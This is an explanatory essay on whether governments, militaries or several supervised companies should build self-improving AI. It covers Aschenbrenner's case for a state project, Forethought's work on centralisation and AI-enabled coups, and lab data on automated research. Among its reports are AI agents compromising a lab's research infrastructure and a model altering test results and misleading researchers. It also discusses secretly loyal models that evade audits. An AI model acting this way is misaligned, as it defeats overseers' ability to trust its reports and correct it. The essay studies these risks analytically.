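# Governments, militaries and companies as builders of self-improving AI, and how the builder affects the risk

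## Self-improving AI and the ways a state can control who builds it

Self-improving AI is AI that does the research and engineering needed to build more capable AI. People in the field often call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. At the end of 2026, a handful of companies lead this work, and their AI systems already do a good part of it. Some people want a government to take over the work. Others would leave it with several companies under state supervision, and a third group thinks no government or company could build such systems and stay in control of them. The dispute goes back to a 1965 argument about what happens once machines become good at designing machines.

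### The intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how AI could improve itself in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (condition reproduced in a book extract on Bookmate). But he also opened the paper by declaring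 that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The usual word for Good's machine today is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

His argument leaves open how fast AI would improve itself. The loop can slow down rather than speed up if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and a machine that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies possible feedback in AI software, chip quality and the capacity to manufacture chips at scale. A software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new factories. The paper also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the respondents thought there was at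 least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of that point. Expected dates have since moved considerably closer.

Self-improvement has begun with systems well short of the ultraintelligent machine that Good wrote as though it would start with. A company trains a model, and its engineers use that model for part of the work on the next, such as writing code, running experiments and tracing faults in training runs. The next model arrives sooner or is better, and does a larger part of the work. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the final stage, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Richard Socher, who runs a start-up called Recursive, makes a similar distinction. Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y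 experto automejora recursiva* quotes him as saying that many people confuse self-improvement with automated research, which he regards as a very weak form of it. In his view, a fully self-improving system would have access to everything that shapes it, from the training data onward, while still working towards goals that humans had set.

### How much of the work AI already does

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the leading American ones, all privately owned. China's leading developers are also private or quasi-private firms, which the government steers through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of computing power. The race between the top developers is close. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger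 Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied on one widely used index of benchmark scores.

Anthropic's June essay has the most detailed account of AI at work on AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The company also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to get the same result faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

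The evidence is more mixed on whether AI models can choose what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off on an unproductive detour and asked its models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The essay also describes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) working on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

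OpenAI's figures show the same trend. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, put the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours at 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to the blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist.

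All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. The main outside check comes from METR, an independent research organisation that spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still ran the process. However, Mowshowitz allows some chance that the change in trend reflects Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. METR also disclosed, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

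Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive. Self-reports of this kind tend to run high, which may explain part of the gap between that figure and the twofold gain in progress. Another part may come from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic's essay applies to its own organisation. It holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If tools speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole runs 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. With *k* at 12, a doubling requires *s* to be about 55 percent. Even infinitely fast tools for that same 55 percent would make the whole only 2.2 times as fast. On this rough reckoning, further acceleration depends much more on how much of the remaining work AI can take over than on how fast it does the work it already has.

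The models doing this work are often unreleased. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were behind the gains it measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes protein designs by an unreleased "internal research model". Companies also withhold finished models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of its instructions. A government that monitors only the products on sale therefore sees the frontier as it was some months ago.

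Anthropic's essay describes three possible outcomes. Progress might stall, which the company thinks unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people still set the direction, which is where Anthropic believes it is heading. Or AI might improve itself without human direction, at a pace limited by the supply of computing power. The company would like the world to have the option of slowing down, and expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

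### Loss of control and decisive strategic advantage

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an important AI system. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the software service it used to train its models, then restored it under heavy restrictions. Control was not lost, because people noticed the compromise and the shutdown worked.

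Self-improvement could also weaken human control less visibly. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes a model that alters test results or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each contribution looks like ordinary work, but any that passes review weakens the safety measures that later models depend on. After several generations of this, staff might still be able to shut the model down but have no reliable way to tell that they should. Anthropic likewise warns that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

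A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Nuclear deterrence, for example, rests on submarines and mobile launchers that an attacker cannot find. A state whose AI could locate all of them, or build an impenetrable missile defence, could threaten others without fearing retaliation. Whether AI could do this is contested. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even against superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly.

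A decisive advantage leaves some group of people in charge, unlike a loss of control. Fear of a rival gaining that advantage is a reason to hurry, while fear of losing control is a reason to go slowly. A related danger, power concentration, can arise inside a single country. It means that so few people control advanced AI that others cannot check them, and a builder could cause it even if its AI were perfectly obedient.

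### Five kinds of control

Strictly, a monopoly means that only one developer can build frontier AI. In arguments about the state, people tend to use the word much more broadly, conflating five powers that a government can hold separately. The Cairo Review makes a similar criticism of the term "nationalization", which obscures who has custody of a model, who may use it and who makes the final decisions.

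Owning the developer is the most familiar of these powers. It gives the state a share of the profits and usually seats on the board, but not necessarily any say over daily research. The US government, for example, owns part of the chipmaker Intel, which still has its own management.

A state commands the work when it decides what the developer trains, for what purpose and with what safeguards. If a government does this directly, through a military or civilian body, the work is a state project. An ordinary customer has no such power. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In soft nationalisation, which falls between commanding the work and being a customer, a state directs privately owned AI companies through contracts, access rules, export controls and similar means.

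A government may instead control release, or who gets to use a finished model. Companies mostly decide this themselves, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. For self-improving AI, controlling release comes late, because a developer can use an unreleased model to work on the next one.

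A state can intervene earlier by rationing compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. This limits how many experiments a developer can run, whatever the experiments are for. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, their share of the chips in one large category of training fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A ration would have covered all the models. Rations become less effective as methods improve, however. In a talk for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown explained that a fourfold "compute multiplier", a discovery that makes training more efficient, lets the company train the same model on a quarter of the compute. Brown expects Claude to find such multipliers by itself.

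Stopping rivals is the only one of the five methods that creates a monopoly, and the one that reaches beyond a state's borders. It involves holding back competitors at home and abroad and guarding the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. This protects a lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

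A state can hold some of these powers without the others, as an invented case shows. The country of Norland has one frontier developer, Halden. The government buys 60 percent of Halden's shares and passes a law requiring the company to get a permit before it offers a model to anyone outside. The minister announces that Norland has nationalised AI. But the founders kept special shares that leave research decisions to them, Halden rents its chips from data centres abroad, and a company in the neighbouring country is four months behind. Halden then finishes a model that can do most of its researchers' work, and the regulator refuses the permit. No customer gets the model, but inside the company ten thousand copies of it start building its successor. Norland owns most of Halden and can veto a release, but it cannot direct the research, slow it down or hold back the company in the neighbouring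 country.

If the government had sold its shares in Halden and spent the money on moving the data centres into the country, it could have slowed the company within a day without owning any of it. The neighbour would then have caught up by the end of the summer.

Any real government that wants to influence the development of self-improving AI faces the same three questions as Norland's minister. Can it choose who builds the AI? Can it keep other builders from matching the one it chooses? Would doing either change the risk that people lose control of the AI?

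## The case for a single government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner would answer yes to all three questions, though he is least sure of the last. He worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than its supervisors. By his own account, the company dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about poor security. That June he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter "IV. The Project" is the best-known case for putting a government in charge of superintelligence.

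In this chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take over the work by about 2027 or 2028, and he also argues that it should. He calls the prediction his main claim, but he spends most of the chapter defending the recommendation.

### Why Aschenbrenner wants the state in command

Aschenbrenner's reasoning starts from military power, and his example in Situational Awareness is the 1991 Gulf War. A US-led coalition with a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a billion or more automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's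 advantage over Iraq. He thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the comparison holds only if superintelligence also defeats nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, through better sensors, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. These are guesses about machines nobody has built. The factories would have to be built first, and Fearon's point about countermeasures applies to these technologies too.

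The next step in the argument is that a government could protect models from theft better than companies can. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals a model able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, and uses it to start an explosion of its own. In 2024 he thought the companies had barely begun to prepare for this. Situational Awareness reports that Google DeepMind, possibly the best defended of them, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner cites thought China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and estimated that only something close to a government project would bring the odds below ten percent. A government can jail people for leaking, vet staff far more intrusively than an employer can, and draw on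 what its own spies know about breaking in.

The US government has lost secrets too, including the 22 million security-clearance files on Aschenbrenner's own list of espionage successes. A bigger weakness in the argument is its assumption that the government must run a company to protect it. Intelligence agencies could vet staff, test defences and guard data centres at several companies at once. Aschenbrenner replies that security slows research, and that no company will accept a 10 percent slowdown while its competitors carry on at full speed. A rule binding every American developer would solve that problem without merging them.

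Aschenbrenner thinks rules would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of the newest model look ambiguous and a three-month delay might settle the matter, but then spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A regulator working through safety standards could not decide in time whether to delay, and Aschenbrenner does not trust a start-up to make that decision. Competing companies would be tempted to press on. A single project with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety, but a two-month lead would leave no time for that. He admits that he is not confident a government would handle this well, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

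Aschenbrenner also distrusts the heads of AI companies. Once AI does most of a company's work, its chief executive could attempt a coup without the employees' cooperation. He would rather rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained American governments for two centuries. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to restrain that company, but its first serious attempt failed. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign.

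Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted inherited institutions over new designs. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, argues that Burke also distrusted sudden change, so a follower of his would rather strengthen the governance of several companies than rush their work under one chain of command. Relying on the generals is also a problem, because if AI can replace employees who might defy a chief executive, it can replace soldiers who might defy a president. Aschenbrenner recognizes this risk in dictatorships, which he thinks perfectly obedient robot police could make permanent.

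His design is milder than the talk of a new Manhattan Project suggests. He expects a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, in which the companies would work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Other democracies would join, and companies would later sell civilian versions, much as Boeing used its bomber work to develop the 707 airliner. In Norland's terms, the state would command the work and stop rivals but would not need to own anything.

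### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner bases his prediction of a government AI project on how governments behave in emergencies. In February 2020 American officials were still playing down the coronavirus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project also began late. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, but the full effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to become somber around 2026 or 2027 and the AI project to be running sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expects an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

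Dubach has checked these forecasts against events, most recently in August 2026, and the technical ones did well. Aschenbrenner foresaw models that improve by thinking longer before they answer, and a shortage of electricity rather than chips. He also predicted that AI would soon master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best score was about 60 percent when he wrote, and it had reached 94 percent by May 2026.

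Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did badly. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions for the purpose, and no coalition of democracies had formed. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 used the language of the Manhattan Project, but it directed national laboratories to work on AI for science and left the companies as they were. Aschenbrenner had also expected tighter export controls, but in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China if the government got 25 percent of the revenue.

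His window stays open until the end of 2028. The US government has become much more forceful this year, as the order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models showed, but it is still far from running the research. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said he had long felt that it might be better if a government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but he did not think this very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, expects nationalisation if AI companies take away white-collar jobs while snubbing the military. He thinks public anger would be the trigger, even without superintelligence.

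Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable and its competence an open question, and he agrees that a correct forecast would not show that the takeover was a good idea. Inevitability would be a reason to prepare, because a government that is going to step in anyway does better with two years to vet people and build secure sites than if it starts in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But preparing also makes the takeover more likely if it is avoidable.

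### From an essay to a programme

In November 2024 the idea gained official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, makes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its key recommendations. It recommends that Congress authorise and fund multi-year executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers' orders.

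So even the official proposal left the companies in private hands. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan and Apollo projects had also worked through contracts with industry. When Axios asked about the danger that humans could lose control, he said that there were risks to confront along the way and that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That is a reason to want America to build it first, but it does not address the possibility that whoever builds it first may be unable to control it.

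The commission also presented little evidence of a race, and none that China was running a crash programme to build AGI. Kuiken thought America should assume China would surprise it, and not wait for American spies to report that it had fallen behind. The same reasoning would justify a crash programme against almost any rival at any time. In the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to have been ahead.

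The commission left the practical details to others, and Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, tried to work them out in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading AI companies. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in America.

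Their findings on sabotage are more concrete. In November 2024 they toured a large data centre, built for about $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One of the operators described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. China could also tamper with many of the site's parts or cut off their supply. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small controller chips that monitor servers even when the servers are switched off.

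Sabotage also makes theft easier. If an attacker wrecks the one secure data centre, the project has to stop or move its models somewhere less secure, where a spy can copy them. Several teams had preliminarily concluded that builders could not bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard. Harris and Harris therefore want new sites, far from cities. They also want the government to secure American research before speeding it up, since faster progress at a company with poor security helps China as well. Meanwhile, the United States would disrupt Chinese AI projects.

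The proposed chain of command borrows from the one for nuclear weapons. Planners would decide in advance which decisions an operator may take alone, which need several independent approvals and which must go to someone who answers to voters. The project would also test whether anyone in the chain was under duress or foreign influence. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would use it unsupervised. An official responsible for AI control would report directly to the project's leaders and have some power over development. The people overseeing the project would talk to researchers directly, without relying on managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also proposes protections for dissenters and an emergency pause that either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger.

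Harris and Harris would put the Energy Department in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the state could run such a project day to day. They therefore propose a partnership in which private investors keep paying for more capable models and earn returns on whatever the project can safely sell. The government would supervise the project and pay for the security, control and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

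Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the interviews are anonymous and the authors blacked out long passages. A national project would also probably lead China to speed up its own. China would know about it from the start, since everyone the authors asked agreed that nobody could hide a data centre of this size. The authors reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China just as much. That may be right, but it doesn't make the project any safer. They also say that much of their security advice is worth following without a national project, so their case for better security is stronger than their case for a single builder. They accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable, and in that case they want America to have the option of not building it.

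### If the first builder ends up governing the world

One argument for government leadership does not depend on the threat of Chinese espionage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that people can make AGI do what they intend. The AGI's builders then have to decide whose wishes it follows, and the obvious choice is their own governing board. If an intelligence explosion quickly turned that AGI into superintelligence, the board would have a decisive strategic advantage. It might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board could choose to give the power back, but until it did, it would in effect be the government of the world.

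Forethought, a research organisation, then asks what kind of body should hold that much power. Company boards were not designed to govern countries. AGI that obeyed a chief executive would probably mean autocracy, and AGI that obeyed shareholders would put a small part of society in charge of everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers a government to a company, and several governments to one, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Its proposed project would admit only democracies, which would fix their voting weights in advance because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, began under similar temporary terms. Countries left outside would get a large share of the benefits and credible promises that the project would respect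 their sovereignty.

The case for admitting only democracies relies partly on measuring representation in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought concludes that most of the gain comes from avoiding autocracy. But the second step adds far more people, since a coalition representing several hundred million would leave out more than seven billion.

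A deeper objection follows from Forethought's own view that a private company is the builder least likely to become a world government, because the state it operates in can watch it and take it over by force. A government has no such supervisor, and a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain would have even fewer rivals able to check it. So the builder Forethought recommends is also the one most likely to end up ruling the world. Forethought replies that a state would seize a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.

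It is also unclear who would enforce the expiry date on a body that could disarm every army. Forethought holds these views weakly. It says the chance of a world government makes its recommendations more attractive, but does not claim that they are the best overall.

### The democratic case for public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the American journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the AI companies because nobody elected the people who run them. He begins with a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman sees this as a company deciding how many deaths the public should tolerate. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and keeps working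 on AI. The public cannot see inside the companies, so it cannot tell whether such forecasts are honest warnings or a way to impress investors.

Many readers took the column as a call for a bailout, since France had paid owners huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called it "a sovereignty question" and suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Karp, arguing from the opposite side, had raised a similar suspicion. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), he thinks AI companies have become more open to government intervention because they want the state to take on their legal liabilities, such as copyright claims. Confiscation would stop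 shareholders from profiting from this, but the state might still take on the lawsuits.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a less drastic measure, a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders's justification is that companies built AI from humanity's collective writing, art and research. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that everyone builds on earlier work, and that learning from a book does not make its author, let alone the state, part-owner of the result. This is a fair reply to Sanders, but it does not address Ackerman's argument, which depends on how dangerous the technology is and would apply even if the companies had paid for every word.

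A government might not be any more accountable than a company, which is a problem for Ackerman's argument. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain threat. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) explains that this designation would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others to cut their business ties with Anthropic. Anthropic sued. A nationalised Anthropic could hardly have refused, and it would have had no independent owners to take the Pentagon to court. Voters could still remove the government at the next election, but only if they knew what it was doing with the models, and a project built to keep out foreign spies would hide that from most of them too. During the Second World War, even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that, Aschenbrenner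 suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

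## The case for several private companies under state supervision

Opponents of a single government project would leave frontier AI to several companies and have the state set safety rules, help keep spies out and block work that is too dangerous. They want to preserve checks on the government, such as Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if all Western AGI development, which is mostly American, were merged into one project. They think a merger would probably reduce racing between Western developers but would also concentrate power. Its effects on the race with China and on security against theft could go either way.

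### Racing and theft

Competition tempts companies to neglect safety, as Aschenbrenner feared, and also gives them a reason to let their AI work without waiting for staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions are idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for human input. A company that eliminated this wait could in principle finish the same sessions in a fifth of the time, and its competitors would have to do the same or fall behind. A single project would face less of this pressure, though its teams might still compete with each other.

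Forethought expects the benefit of merging the companies to be modest. Rules binding every company could reduce racing without a merger. Competition can also make AI safer, because companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. But customers see only the products on sale and cannot tell whether a model inside the company is quietly altering test results, so the safety of self-improving AI would depend mostly on the regulator.

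A bigger lead over China would let the United States slow down when AI first becomes dangerous, so going faster now could reduce racing later. The United States might gain that lead by pooling all its chips in one project, but China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy or try fewer ideas than several companies would. China might even try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

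A lead also helps only if its holder is willing to slow down and let it shrink. A government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

Forethought accepts that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack sooner, before the defences were ready. Three companies with 2,000 staff each would together have fewer people to bribe than one project with 10,000. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive.

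They see no reason why the government could not protect several companies to the necessary standard, but they admit they are not security experts. If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief only needs to steal from the one with the worst defences, so even that company would have to meet the standard. Harris and Harris thought Chinese intelligence had already penetrated all of the companies.

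### How one project concentrates power

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on the concentration of power, which a merger of the developers would begin by removing rivals. When there are several developers, each employs people who could recognise misconduct at another and would gain by exposing it. After a merger, these people would all work for the same organisation, which would also have more chips and money than any of the companies had.

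Under a single project, the public's access to AI would get worse. A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a competitor, but a single project would not face that risk. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties might therefore have to use much weaker AI than the project's leaders use.

A single project would also be closer to the president. Any frontier developer will probably work with the US government, but a president has limited time and can get far more involved with one project than with five. That could make supervision easier, but it would also make the project and the government less independent, and so less able to check each other.

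In the extreme case, a small group could seize the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how this might happen once AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, but the plotters still needed soldiers who would obey them and other units that would not intervene. Soldiers in established democracies rarely cooperate with a coup, but military robots would if their makers had trained them to obey one person. A president could argue that robots should follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the military might accept robots that followed even his illegal orders.

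Plotters could also give an AI a secret loyalty, which means deliberately training it to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. Self-improving AI makes this much easier. A project head who has replaced the human researchers with obedient AI can order it to build a secretly loyal successor, and no other human needs to know. That model could then train the same loyalty into its own successors, which could eventually design the robots that the armed forces buy.

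Forethought illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which a state loses control to the director it chose for its own AI project. The project, Prometheus, takes over all frontier AI development in 2030. The director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it build secret loyalties into every later system. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

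The story depends on there being a single project. No outside auditor knows enough to find the hidden loyalty, and the project's own audits rely on AI that may share it. With several developers of similar ability, one company's models could inspect another's. The military could also buy from several suppliers, so a plotter would control only some of its robots. But the suppliers would have to be independent, because if they all used the same developer's AI to design their robots, they could all pass on the same loyalty.

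*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in a way that escapes black-box auditing, which tests a model only through its answers. It also mentions a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far less serious than plotting a coup, and it would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had intended it, but it shows that a released model can favour one person's opinions.

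A coup would also make a loss of control over AI more likely. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they cannot easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have given it an easy way to take power.

### Companies can concentrate power too

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a single organisation in control of AGI would reward its most ruthless members, because they would fight hardest to reach the top. The same would be true of a company that got far enough ahead of its competitors. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create secret loyalties, and that a chief executive could easily demand obedient AI inside a private company.

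Human staff already see very little of what the AI does. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calculate that people at Anthropic review at most about one in a million records of its AI agents' activity. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and humans read about 50 of them. In August 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but the figures make Aschenbrenner's worry about coups by chief executives more realistic.

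State supervision is meant to catch this, but the companies choose what to disclose, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the US government's AI standards body to set a minimum standard for reporting how much research, review and decision-making the companies have handed over to AI. A government that ran its own project would have the right to see everything, but its officials would still face millions of records a week and would probably also use AI to read them.

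The first company to automate its research might also improve so much faster than the others that they no longer mattered. Forethought suggests that the government could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. The second measure would limit the lead directly, but every sale would give spies another place to steal powerful weights from.

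A state project could have checks built into it. It might train and test models but leave competing companies to adapt and sell them. Legislators, courts and allied governments could oversee it, and its rules could stop any one official from making the main decisions alone. Hadshar and Davidson object that all these checks would be a matter of policy. A company shares its models because it would lose business otherwise, while a state project that had become powerful enough could stop sharing. They have not seen a design that convinces them. Their argument is weaker for a company's internal checks, which are also a matter of policy. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Altman but had to accept his return within a week.

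Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", because the added risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship outweighs its fairly small benefits. They hold this view loosely and say nobody should be very confident of the opposite either. They would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain racing at home, or if China turned out not to speed up in response. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

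Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they think AI itself is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who put it at 50 percent would worry more about racing and less about coups. That alone would not reverse the conclusion, because Hadshar and Davidson also expect a merger to do little to prevent such a catastrophe. A critic would have to show that a single project would be more careful, or at least that competition from China would not cancel out the extra time gained by merging.

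### A company that anyone can buy into

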